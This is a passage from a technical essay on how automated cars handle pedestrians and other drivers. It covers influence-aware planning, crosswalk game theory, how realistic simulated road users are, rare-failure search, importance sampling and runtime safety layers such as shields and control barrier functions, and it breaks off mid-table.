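This kind of planning is alarming at the crossing. A perfectly rational adult never steps in front of a car that won't slow down, so the planner treats holding speed as safe. The noisily rational model would assign a small probability to the adult stepping out. Sadigh names planning with the probabilities of different responses, instead of only the most likely one, as an important next step.

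Her thesis also tests how wrong the model of the driver has to be before the car is in danger. Suppose the driver's true reward always differs from the learned reward by less than $\delta$. The driver might then choose any action that scores within $2\delta$ of the best one under the learned reward, which could be up to $\delta$ too low for that action and up to $\delta$ too high for the best one. A solver searches these actions for the one that is worst for the automated car. In a simulated lane change, the solver found a safety violation at $\delta = 0.11$. At an intersection it found one at $\delta = 0.025$, and by $0.05$ the cars collided.

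Sadigh looked for a realistic value of $\delta$ by asking a person to choose between two trajectories 100 times. She settled on 0.1, four times the threshold at the intersection. The thesis gives a "confidence level" of 0.74 for this bound but writes it with the symbol it defined as the tolerated error, so the confidence might be 74% or only 26%, and neither is high enough to support a claim that the car is safe.

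A car can also be programmed to test how a nearby driver behaves. Sadigh added a reward for reducing uncertainty about the driver, which led the car to edge into the driver's lane or inch into an intersection. Eight people drove alongside it, sometimes while playing a game on a phone. The software distinguished attentive from distracted drivers better when the car made these moves than when it only observed. But in some cases the car came dangerously close to the other vehicle or hit it, which Sadigh attributes to shortcomings in the car's basic reward.

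The car could also back off. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes a car that abandons a merge if it senses that the other driver is distracted. The equivalent at the crossing would be to roll towards the adult and see if they react, but that would be experimenting on a bystander without their knowledge.

A model of how people respond to an automated car can become less accurate as they gain experience with the car. Sagheb and colleagues had 45 people online and ten in a driving simulator each meet an influence-aware car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car was rewarded for slowing them down. It often succeeded at first, but by the end the online participants chose to pass more often and the simulator drivers got further along the road. The simulator drivers had practised alone until they reached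 expert scores, so improved skill is unlikely to explain their change. At the roundabout, the online participants rarely gave way even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had priority.

Participants earned points for progress and could not be hurt, which probably made them bolder than they would be in traffic. Still, the experiment shows that people can learn to resist a car's influence within a few dozen encounters. Sagheb and colleagues responded with a planner that also models how a person's strategy is changing. In a further study with 20 drivers, it influenced people more consistently than earlier methods did. It is debatable whether such a planner should be used on public roads, since the participants in the first study were learning to resist pressure from the car.

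### A game of chicken at the crossing

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to examine what happens when pedestrians know that a car will always give way. He compares a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The payoffs below are invented, with the pedestrian's first and the car's second:

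| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | 1, 0 | −1,000, −100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

This game has two stable outcomes, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car gives way, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. Which one people settle on depends on what they expect. If the pedestrian thinks the car will keep going with probability $q$, stepping out is worth

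$$(1-q) - 1{,}000\,q$$

which is better than waiting only if $q$ is below about 1 in 1,000. If one human driver in 100 is drunk, distracted or impatient, the pedestrian should wait, even with the right of way. If an automated car fails to give way only once in a million encounters, the pedestrian should step out.

In a 2016 blog post, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball imagines that in 2050 automated cars have led people to cross the street at will, and traffic in dense city centres is gridlocked. Cities could respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or redesign their streets for pedestrians.

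He adds the condition that the car must have enough distance to brake. Pedestrians can't see how much distance it needs, and that changes with the weather. Suppose somebody spends all summer stepping out 25 m in front of automated cars travelling at 13.4 m/s. The cars always stop in time because they need only 21.7 m. The person learns to expect this, but on a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², a car given the same 25 m would still be travelling at 8.4 m/s (19 mph) when it reached the crossing.

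A car could discourage people from stepping out in front of it by sometimes not giving way. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, analysed a game in which a car and a pedestrian approach step by step and can signal only through their positions. In their solution, both must accept some chance of a collision. A car that accepts no risk gives pedestrians little reason to give way, but no company could openly program its cars to take that chance.

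The evidence on how people actually behave is mixed. The 67 people in the *Ghost Driver* study generally dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross, and they apparently didn't take advantage of the missing driver. But a brief encounter gives people no chance to learn that the car always stops, so this doesn't refute Millard-Ball. Sagheb's participants had 36 chances to learn and did become bolder, but they were drivers in a simulation.

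People also have to recognise an automated car before they can take advantage of it. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that, while automated cars are still spreading, pedestrians may wait to cross because they are unsure who is driving. This uncertainty deters pedestrians less in cities with robotaxis, whose large roof sensors are easy to spot.

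Recent experience in San Francisco suggests that a very cautious car struggles in city traffic. Late in 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had been making its cars more assertive and considered this necessary for expanding there. This is only weak evidence for the crosswalk game, since a timid car would struggle even if nobody exploited it. It also means that some people formed their expectations of these cars under an earlier driving policy.

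A better test would be to count how often people step out in front of robotaxis and in front of ordinary cars at the same crossings. Counting would need to start before the robotaxis arrive and continue after each major change to their driving policy.

### Drivers around an automated car

Human drivers can also come to rely on an automated car's caution. Sagheb and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that, as automated cars become more common, people change how closely they expect to be able to follow and leave more of the responsibility for avoiding crashes to the automated car.

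Experiments suggest that people differ in how they change their behaviour around automated cars. In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior following an autonomous vehicle* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), people drove behind an automated car on a test track. When drivers could tell that the car was automated, those who trusted the technology followed more closely and those who distrusted it kept further back. An average over both groups could show no change even if some drivers were following dangerously closely.

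Suppose an automated car and the car behind it are both travelling at 13.4 m/s, one second (13.4 m) apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to respond. If the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² for an adult at the kerb and the driver then brakes equally hard, the driver hits it at about 9 m/s (20 mph). If the automated car slows at 2.7 m/s² and the driver reacts and brakes as before, the cars don't collide. If the automated car starts early enough, either rate protects the adult, but only the gentler one also protects the people in the car behind.

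Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) found in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* that rear-end crashes were the most common type in the state's early reports. Unexpected braking by the automated cars could explain this, but the pattern doesn't prove it, since the companies had to report minor bumps that human drivers often don't. A driver who hits a car from behind is usually at fault, so counting only the crashes that an automated car legally caused would miss most of the rear-end crashes to which its braking contributed.

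Drivers can also cut into the gap in front of an automated car if they expect it to brake. The car must then drop back to restore a safe distance, which opens a gap for the next driver. Millard-Ball warns that automated cars might do this to one another, because each could rely on the other to yield. He also expects cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane more often.

Drivers who aren't trying to exploit an automated car can still misread it, particularly if its policy learned through self-play what Cornelisse and colleagues call "alien" conventions.

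### Early braking and external displays

The way a car moves can make it clearer what it will do next. Suppose the automated car is 40 m from the crossing, travelling at 13.4 m/s, and is going to give way. If it brakes gently at once, after two seconds it is 16 m away and has slowed to 9.4 m/s. If it waits 1.3 s and then brakes hard, after two seconds it is 13 m away and still travelling at 12.2 m/s. The car will stop in time either way, but braking early gives the adult much longer to see that it is slowing.

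Researchers call such movements implicit signals, and a car's position in the lane can be one too. In a simulation in Sadigh's thesis, the automated car slowed and shifted away from a driver beside it to find out whether the driver wanted to merge. This made room, and the driver completed the merge sooner. But an implicit signal can have more than one meaning. An adult may take early slowing as an invitation to cross when the car is only slowing for a bend. People also differ in how much slowing they need to see before they cross, as they did in Markkula and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment.

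Some developers therefore propose external displays, such as a light strip or a written message, to show whether the car is giving way. Findings about their usefulness conflict. In *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles*, Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) tested a display on the front of a vehicle and concluded that pedestrians relied mostly on familiar cues, such as the vehicle's distance, and made little use of the display.

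In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2022) found a stronger effect in virtual reality. Their 60 participants each faced 50 approaching cars, some with a display that lit up when the car was giving way. People trusted a car more when it had the display, and they crossed earlier if the display came on before the car began to brake. The different settings may explain part of the conflict, because people can learn to use a reliable display when they see it dozens of times in one session but may ignore it when they see it briefly on a street.

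The same learning can make a display dangerous. Kaleefathullah and colleagues included trials in which the display lit up but the car kept going, and 35% of participants walked into the road the first time this happened. Participants who had always seen the display come on a second after braking began were not significantly less likely to walk out than those who had seen it come on a second before, although the later timing might be expected to teach people to check the car's speed first.

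## Testing against simulated road users

A company tests most drafts of a driving policy in simulation because it can't try every draft on the public to see how people respond. In the simulation, the policy drives a virtual car and a model of human behavior controls all the other road users. In February 2026, Waymo said its software had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Simulated miles are cheap and injure nobody. But the number of crashes in them depends on how the simulated road users behave, and it is hard to check whether they behave like people.

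### Replayed traffic

The simplest method is to replay a recording of a real drive. Engineers put the new policy in place of the recorded car, and all other road users repeat their recorded movements. This requires no model of human behavior, because those movements come from real people. The replay is accurate if the policy drives exactly as the recorded car did.

If the policy drives differently from the recorded car, the replay becomes unrealistic because the other road users don't react. For example, the recorded car might have passed the crossing at a steady 13.4 m/s with another car 20 m behind. If the new policy slows at 2.7 m/s² for the adult at the kerb, the replayed car behind keeps to its recorded speed and hits the automated car 3.8 s later, although almost any real driver would have braked. *CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls such false collisions the "ghost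 effect".

Replay can also hide a danger. In the same recording, the adult stood still as the car went past, so the replayed adult stands still even when the new policy slows down. A real adult might take the slowing as an invitation to cross, step out and then hesitate. The policy passes without being tested on this reaction to its braking.

In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) conclude that replay makes people look much more aggressive than they are, because replayed road users never change course for anyone. They also find that cars controlled by simple rules, such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), give way too readily.

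### Simulated road users that react

A reactive simulation advances in short steps, often a tenth of a second each. At every step, the policy chooses the car's next movement and the human model chooses everyone else's. Montali and colleagues write this as

$$q(o_t \mid o_{<t}) = \pi(o_t^{\text{car}} \mid o_{<t})\; q(o_t^{\text{people}} \mid o_{<t})$$

where $o_t$ is the position of everybody at step $t$ and $o_{<t}$ is everything up to then, including the map. The second factor on the right stands in for $P_{\text{people}}$. Since $o_{<t}$ includes the car's recent movements, a simulated adult can start to cross because the car has slowed.

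Many recent simulators get this factor from a network that works much like a language model. One of them, SMART, divides recorded movement into half-second pieces and learns a vocabulary of typical ones. It then predicts the next piece for every road user, moves them all accordingly and predicts again.

### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

In 2023, Waymo launched a public competition for such simulators, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Each entry receives about one second of a recorded scene and must produce 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds, simulating up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each.

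Measuring the distance between simulated and recorded paths would be unfair, because an adult who waited could just as realistically have crossed. The challenge instead measures how probable the recorded future was, judging by the 32 simulated ones. It does so separately for nine features, which *UniMM* (2025) sorts into three groups:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, and the rate of turning and its change.
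- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, collisions, and time to collision.
- **Map:** distance to the edge of the road, and leaving the road.

For each feature $F$, the scoring software builds a histogram from the simulated futures and looks up the recorded value. As *ECoSim* (2026) sets out, the penalty for a recorded path $x^*$ is

$$-\log p\big(F(x^*)\big)$$

If the recorded adult is standing still three seconds into the scene, and the simulated adult is also standing still at that moment in 24 of the 32 futures, the recorded speed has a probability of 0.75 and the penalty is 0.29. If the recorded adult is walking instead, and the simulated adult walks at that speed in only one future, the penalty is 3.5. The challenge combines all nine features into one weighted realism score, where higher is better.

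This is a sensible way to compare ordinary traffic, but the scale is narrow. When *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* applied the score to 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, recorded traffic scored 0.80, SMART 0.74, IDM traffic 0.67 and random movement 0.41. IDM traffic scored fairly close to recorded traffic, although IDM drivers only follow their lane and the car ahead.

The score also barely reflects rare behaviour. In one of the invented towns, the true rate at which adults step out is one in 1,000. A simulator that reproduces this rate would get about the same score as one in which nobody ever steps out, because in 97% of scenes none of its 32 futures contains an adult stepping out. Yet only the first simulator can test whether the car stops in time when an adult does step out.

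Simulators with good realism scores also produce too many collisions of other kinds. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports realism scores of about 0.76 for two leading simulators, and collision rates of 4.7% and 5.5%. In any real city, crashes occur in a far smaller share of eight-second scenes.

Wang and colleagues trace some of the abnormal behaviour of simulated road users to the recordings used for training. A car's sensors may record a driver ahead braking but miss the obstacle the driver braked for. A network trained on this recording can learn that drivers sometimes stop for no reason. To correct such behaviour, they use a simulator to generate many possible futures, label collisions and rule violations in them as abnormal, and train a second network to recognise these. During simulation, the second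 network makes abnormal movements less likely. This reduced collisions by 31.2% without retraining the simulator.

Filtering out collisions and rule-breaking makes ordinary simulated traffic more believable, but it could be a mistake in a safety test because real people sometimes do both. A filter that treats all such behaviour as a simulator fault may also remove an adult who steps out without looking.

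### When the car departs from the recording

A high realism score doesn't show that simulated people react correctly to a new policy. The recording contains only how people behaved around the recorded car, and each entry to the challenge controls the automated car as well as everyone else. The rules require entrants to keep control of the car separable from control of everyone else, so that somebody could substitute another policy for the car, but the scoring never includes a substitution.

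Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactSim-Bench* that software controlling both the car and the pedestrian can coordinate them. If it predicts that the car will slow down and sends an adult pedestrian across, it can also make the car slow down, whereas an independent driving policy might not.

To test this, the researchers took 2,636 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of more than 1,000 hours of recorded driving, and gave the car in each scene a different path from the recorded one. The new path differed mainly in speed in 937 scenes, in sideways position or lane in 900, and in direction in 799. A planning network proposed the paths, a set of rules removed unsuitable ones, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. They wanted paths that forced other road users to react but left those road users a reasonable way to avoid a collision.

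With replayed traffic, the car was in a collision in 83% of the scenes. This doesn't mean that replay fails 83% of the time in general, because the researchers had selected scenes where it would cause trouble. Six learned simulators then took over the other road users, and all did better than replay. The main measure was the average number of road users per scene who caused a collision with the car:

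| Traffic | Simulator also controls the car | Car follows the altered path |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | – | 0.98 |
| SMART (won the 2024 challenge) | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok (won the 2025 challenge) | 0.010 | 0.141 |

The challenge winners caused 11 to 14 times as many collisions when they no longer controlled the car. CATK scored higher than SMART on the usual measures of realism but reacted no better.

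The altered paths also create harder situations, so poor reactions don't explain the whole increase. A perfect result wouldn't prove that a simulator is realistic, since simulated drivers could achieve it by braking impossibly hard. Because the altered paths are fixed in advance, the car in this test never responds to how people react to it.

In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) used a gentler test on 4,393 scenes from Waymo's recordings. They ran each simulator once with control of everyone, and once with control of everyone except the car, which repeated its recorded path. They called the simulator confused if its realism score fell by more than 0.05 in the second run, either for the whole scene or for everyone except the car.

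| Simulator | Realism score | Confused in |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% of scenes |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP scored higher than TrafficBots for realism but produced confused behavior twice as often. In one TrafficBots scene, the car stopped as the light turned yellow, and the simulated vehicle behind drove into it. A policy trained in that simulator could learn that stopping at traffic lights is dangerous.

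TrafficBots showed confusion in 24.8% of scenes when the researchers also scored road users whose presence had affected the car's behaviour. These road users matter most in a safety test, but the challenge doesn't always score them. Schofield and colleagues retrained the network with randomly chosen road users following their recorded paths, with a probability of 10%, so that it learned to cope with traffic outside its control. On the standard set of road users, retraining cut the confusion rate from 16.7% to 7.2% and hardly changed the realism score.

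SMART did almost perfectly in Schofield and colleagues' test but caused a collision in roughly one scene in seven in Zhang and colleagues' ReactSim-Bench. The two studies used different recordings, but the car's behaviour is a likelier explanation for the gap. In the first study the car did what a human driver had done, and SMART had learned from similar drivers, whereas in ReactSim-Bench the car did something new. A new driving policy will sometimes do the same.

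### The same planner in different traffic

If nobody knows which simulated traffic is right, engineers can at least try several kinds. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* did this with 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings, including merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. A run scored 0 if the car caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its destination. Otherwise it scored up to 100 for comfort and for keeping properly to its lane. The average scores were:

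| Planner under test | IDM traffic | Copies of the self-play policy | SMART traffic | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 12.1 |
| PDM, rules that compare 15 options | 24.0 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| Self-play policy | 46.7 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| SMART used as a planner | 27.7 | 33.3 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| PDM combined with self-play | 48.5 | 59.4 | 54.1 | 41.7 |

The self-play policy did best in traffic made up of copies of itself, partly because that traffic was easier. The first two planners and SMART also scored 5 to 6 points higher there than in IDM traffic. The self-play policy gained 13 points, so roughly half of its gain probably came from familiarity with its training partners. It also collided most often in replayed traffic, which is consistent with this explanation.

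Which planner looks better can depend on the traffic used in the test. In replay, SMART almost matches the self-play policy, presumably because it drives much like the recorded drivers, so its movements are compatible with those of the recorded traffic. Among copies of the self-play policy, SMART scores little more than half as high as that policy does. A company that tested in only one kind of traffic would miss this difference.

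Easy scenes cause a similar problem. On nuPlan's widely used Val14 benchmark, which has mostly routine driving and IDM traffic, PDM scores 92 and the self-play policy scores 67. On interPlan, a set of deliberately unusual scenes, both score about 42.

The combined planner uses PDM's rules unless all 15 options fail, and then chooses among the self-play policy's suggestions. It was best or nearly best in every kind of traffic in the table, which is better evidence than a high score in one. But pedestrians and cyclists replayed their recorded movements in all of these tests, so the adult at the kerb would not react to the car.

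### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary simulation is an inefficient way to find rare crashes. If a crash has probability $p$ per run, the relative error of an estimate from $N$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. Suppose one simulated adult in 100,000 steps out in front of the car, and the car hits 40% of those who do. The crash rate is then four per million encounters, and estimating it to within 10% takes about 25 million runs.

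Adaptive stress testing looks for the crashes directly. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for software that keeps aircraft apart, and Koren and colleagues applied it in 2018 to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The search treats the simulated people as opponents of the car and looks for the most probable sequence of movements that ends in a collision:

$$\max_{h_1,\dots,h_T} \sum_{t} \log P(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, c_t) \quad \text{subject to a collision}$$

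Here $h_t$ is what the people are doing at step $t$ and $c_t$ is what the car is doing. Reinforcement learning can carry out the search, with a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for improbable movements. The penalty keeps the search from repeatedly producing pedestrians who sprint at the car. The search might instead produce a case that engineers can address, such as an adult who steps out at a normal walking pace just as a parked van hides them from view.

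Newer searches use learned traffic models instead of simple models of people. In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*, Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) chose a destination for another driver and used a learned simulator to generate how that driver would get there. They selected destinations by Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model estimates, after each run, how close the two cars would come for every untried destination and how uncertain each estimate is. The next run uses a destination where the estimated distance is small, the uncertainty is high, or both.

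They tried this on a planner that assumed other drivers would keep their lane and speed. It had to change lanes on a highway with one other car nearby, which started in a different position in each test:

| Other car starts | Collisions with well-spread random destinations | Collisions with Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% |
| In front, to the right | 12% | 35% |
| Behind | 3% | 21% |

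Each figure comes from 75 runs and measures how well the search works. The figures cannot be read as crash rates, because the search was designed to find collisions. The search varies only where people want to go, so it leaves out drivers who are drunk, distracted or panicking, as Mondelli and colleagues acknowledge.

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for faults in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They read its planning code to find how it switches between situations such as following a lane or turning at a junction. They combined those switches with different movements by other vehicles and kept altering the scenes that came closest to failure. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 causes. They patched four of the causes, and the failures from those four disappeared with no apparent side effects.

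This worked because the planner consists of readable code. Kim and colleagues could measure how many of its decision points their tests had exercised (63%) and correct the faulty ones. A learned policy has no list of situations to work through. If engineers find in a search that it fails to brake for somebody behind a van, they can add such scenes to its training. But retraining changes the weights that control its behaviour everywhere else, so they have to run the search again.

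### Estimating how often failures happen

A list of failures doesn't give a crash rate. Importance sampling can, by making dangerous behaviour common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a run $x$ under the human model, and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulation. If $I(x)$ is 1 for a run that ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, then

$$P(\text{crash}) = \sum_x p(x)\, I(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, I(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, I(x_i)$$

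where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are runs of the altered simulation. The ratio $p/q$ reduces the weight of each crash by as much as the alteration raised its probability.

At the crossing, engineers could make one adult in ten step out instead of one in 100,000. In 1,000 runs, about 100 adults step out and the car hits 40 of them. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 1 in 10,000, so the estimate is

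$$\frac{40 \times 0.0001}{1{,}000} = 0.000004$$

or four per million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million runs to produce 40 crashes.

Engineers using this method need to know roughly which behaviour is dangerous. If they make pedestrians step out more often but leave cyclists' behaviour unchanged, they will probably see no crashes with cyclists in 1,000 runs, so the estimate will usually be too low.

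Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*) by using reinforcement learning to teach the surrounding vehicles when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. They trained only on the moments that mattered for safety and corrected the results with importance weights. They reported that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. The accuracy of the results still depends on $p$, the model of how people normally behave.

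Suppose people step out without looking in one of every 10,000 encounters, but the simulator has them do so in one of every 100,000. If the car hits 40% of them in both cases, the true rate is 40 crashes per million encounters, while the simulator's estimate converges to four. The estimate has a statistical error of about 16% after 10 million ordinary runs and 1.6% after a billion, but it remains ten times too low. Importance sampling converges to the same wrong answer, because $p(x)$ is ten times too small in the weight of every crash.

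Engineers can make such an error easier to correct by reporting separately how often people step out and how often the car hits those who do. If the car hits 40% of the simulated people who step out, and somebody later measures how often real people do that, multiplying the two rates gives a new estimate without another run. But the 40% also depends on how the simulated people behave. If real people step out later or move faster, the car will hit more of them.

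### Generated worlds

Most of the simulators above represent road users as moving boxes on a map. A generative world model instead simulates the car's sensor data. It is a network trained, mainly on video, to continue a scene plausibly. Engineers can use it to test the whole driving stack, including perception.

The Waymo World Model, introduced in February 2026, is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's driving, the layout of the scene (including what other road users do), or the weather and time of day. They can rerun a recorded drive to see whether the car could safely have continued instead of giving way. They can also simulate things that Waymo's cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant or a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

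This is useful for testing whether the software notices unusual objects, but it is less clear how well it tests interaction. If an engineer specifies where the adult at the kerb will walk, the adult follows that path whatever the car does, just as a replayed pedestrian would. If the model generates the adult's movements, they need checking against how real people behave. Waymo's announcement includes demonstrations but no measurements of how accurately simulated people respond to the car. The company told Axios, for *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, that its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date, but it has not shared measurements comparable to Waabi's.

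In the same article, the engineer Philip Koopman asks where the ground truth is when "AI talking to AI" produces the evidence. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, objects to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. Waymo can partly answer these concerns by comparing ordinary simulated scenes with its own recordings, but it has few or no recordings of the rarest scenes, which are the main reason for having a world model.

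Yan and colleagues, whose project includes researchers from Xiaomi, describe two common reasons why simulated road users in world models fail to react to the car. Some models need every road user's future path as an input, so nobody can respond to the car. Others predict what happens next from the car's actions but may learn to ignore those actions. Their model, CausalDrive, receives the first camera image, the car's path and a short text description. Depending on the text, other drivers may give way or rush through when the car edges into a junction.

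Engineers could use such a model to test the car with an adult who waits and with one who runs out. But they choose the adult's behaviour when they write the text, so they can't use the simulation to estimate how often each would happen.

### What Waabi's 99.7% measures

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has published a single figure for the realism of its simulator, 99.7% (Urtasun, 2025, *Simulator realism*). Waabi measured this with its own method, and Urtasun is its founder and chief executive.

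The method compares pairs of drives. Waabi's truck drives a stretch of real road, and the company builds a digital copy of the scene, including the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The same version of the driving software then drives through the copy. The score is

$$(1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$$

where the distance is between the truck's real and simulated paths. If it is relative to how far the truck travelled, 99.7% would mean an average difference of 1.5 m over a 500 m drive.

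Paired tests can reveal simulator errors that comparing overall statistics, as the Waymo challenge does, can miss. Urtasun gives the example of a truck that brakes hard equally often on the road and in simulation. On the road it might be braking for scraps of tyre that it mistakes for obstacles, and in simulation for pedestrians who aren't there. The simulator would then have the right braking rate but the wrong cause, which a paired test would expose.

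The figure measures the truck's path, not the behaviour of anyone around it. When the truck drives the same way in simulation as it did on the road, the simulated people have no reason to act differently from the real ones. A high score is therefore good evidence about sensors, timing and steering, but weak evidence about how people would respond to a different policy. Waabi's examples show lane changes, merging traffic and an exit ramp, but no pedestrian deciding whether to cross.

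An average can also hide rare errors. If the simulated path were perfect in 99 drives out of 100 and off by 30% in the other, the score would still be 99.7%. In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Jamie Shotton of Wayve, another driverless-car company, calls the match a strong result but says its significance is unclear without technical details.

A paired test of simulated pedestrians would need a car that behaves in a new way. Before releasing a new driving policy, a company could publish its simulator's predictions of how often people will step out in front of cars using that policy, then compare the predictions with counts from real crossings after the release.

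## Safety checks that run in the car

A company can leave a learned policy unverified if the runtime safety layer, which can overrule the policy, is simple enough to verify. Engineers then have to prove properties of a few formulas rather than of a network with millions of weights. The idea is older than learned driving. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to one of the paper's co-authors, the computer scientist Lui Sha, who introduced it for control systems under the name Simplex.

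The proof still needs a definition of a safe action. At the crossing, whether the car can safely hold its speed for another tenth of a second depends on what the adult at the kerb might do.

### From proposal to fallback

Bansal and colleagues describe a loop, which a car might run ten times a second:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The safety layer checks it against a set of constraints.
3. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
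4. If it fails, the layer tells the policy which constraints it violated, and the policy proposes another.
5. If that fails too, the layer substitutes a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.

Simpler designs leave out the second attempt and go straight to the fallback.

Suppose the adult steps into the road when the car is 24 m away, travelling at 13.4 m/s and needing 21.7 m to stop. The policy proposes holding that speed for a tenth of a second. This would leave 22.7 m, so the layer accepts the proposal. If the policy then proposes the same action again, the layer rejects it because only 21.3 m would remain. The car brakes unless the policy's next proposal passes the check.

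Bansal and colleagues prove in a few lines that this loop always returns a safe action. The proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action and that conditions stay within the limits the layer was designed for. It also assumes that the car starts in a state with a safe fallback, and that each fallback leads to another such state. If the adult steps out 10 m in front of the car, the loop has no safe action to return.

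The layer also has to locate people. Perception Simplex, the predecessor of this design, finds obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm. Its developers worked out the minimum height at which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at each distance. The algorithm can detect something standing at the kerb, but it cannot determine that it is an adult about to cross.

### Shields, barrier functions and reachability

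A shield works on a simplified version of the scene with a finite number of states. Engineers might divide the car's distance into 50 bands and its speed into 20, and record whether the adult is on the kerb or in the road, which gives 2,000 states. They also list the moves people can make from each state. A solver then finds the states from which the car can always avoid a collision, whichever listed moves people make, and the shield blocks any action that could take the car out of those states. With ten adults, there would be about a million states. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small problems of this kind.

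A control barrier function avoids the list of states. It is a formula $h(s)$ that is positive when the car has a safety margin, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In the version that Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give for a system that acts in discrete steps, every action must satisfy

$$h(s_{k+1}) \ge \rho\, h(s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the margin starts out positive, it can shrink but never become negative. At each step, the safety layer looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the inequality.

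Let the margin $h$ be the distance that would remain between the car and the crossing if the car braked to a stop at 6 m/s² now, ignoring braking delay. With ten checks a second and $\rho = 0.9$, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth between checks. At a steady 13.4 m/s, it shrinks by 1.34 m per check, so the car can hold that speed until the margin falls to 13.4 m, about 28 m from the crossing. At a margin of 10 m, the car must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. The required braking approaches 6 m/s² as the margin approaches zero, so the car slows progressively instead of making a last-moment emergency stop.

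This $h$ treats the crossing as a wall, so the car stops for every adult at the kerb, including one waiting for a bus. To let the car pass, engineers have to put the adult's position into $h$ and assume a limit on how the adult can move. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of a small error in such an assumption. If the margin can shrink by $\epsilon$ more per check than the model allows, it can eventually fall to $\epsilon/(1-\rho)$ below zero. With $\rho = 0.9$, an unmodelled loss of 5 cm per check could leave the margin 50 cm below zero, enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

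Engineers have to find a suitable $h$ themselves, and a cautious choice makes the car brake more than it needs to. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes the largest possible safe set. In discrete time, with $F$ and $W$ as in closed-loop verification, it solves

$$V(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a \min_{w \in W} V\big(F(s,a,w)\big)\right\}$$

where $g(s)$ is the current distance from a collision, negative if one has happened. $V(s)$ is then the closest the car will come to a collision if it always does its best and people always make the worst movement in $W$. The car is safe wherever $V(s)$ is above zero, and the layer needs to intervene only when an action would take it out of that region.

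The calculation is exact in principle but grows very quickly with the number of variables. The car's position, direction and speed take four variables, and the adult's position takes two more. With 100 values for each variable, the computer has to solve the equation for $10^{12}$ states, and a second adult raises that to $10^{16}$. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural approximations of $V$ have made the method practical for larger problems, including walking robots and high-speed racing. But somebody then has to verify the approximation, and Marzari and colleagues say that learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate" the burden of verification.

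| Method | What engineers must assume about people | How it scales |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Which listed moves they can make from each state | The number of states multiplies with each person |
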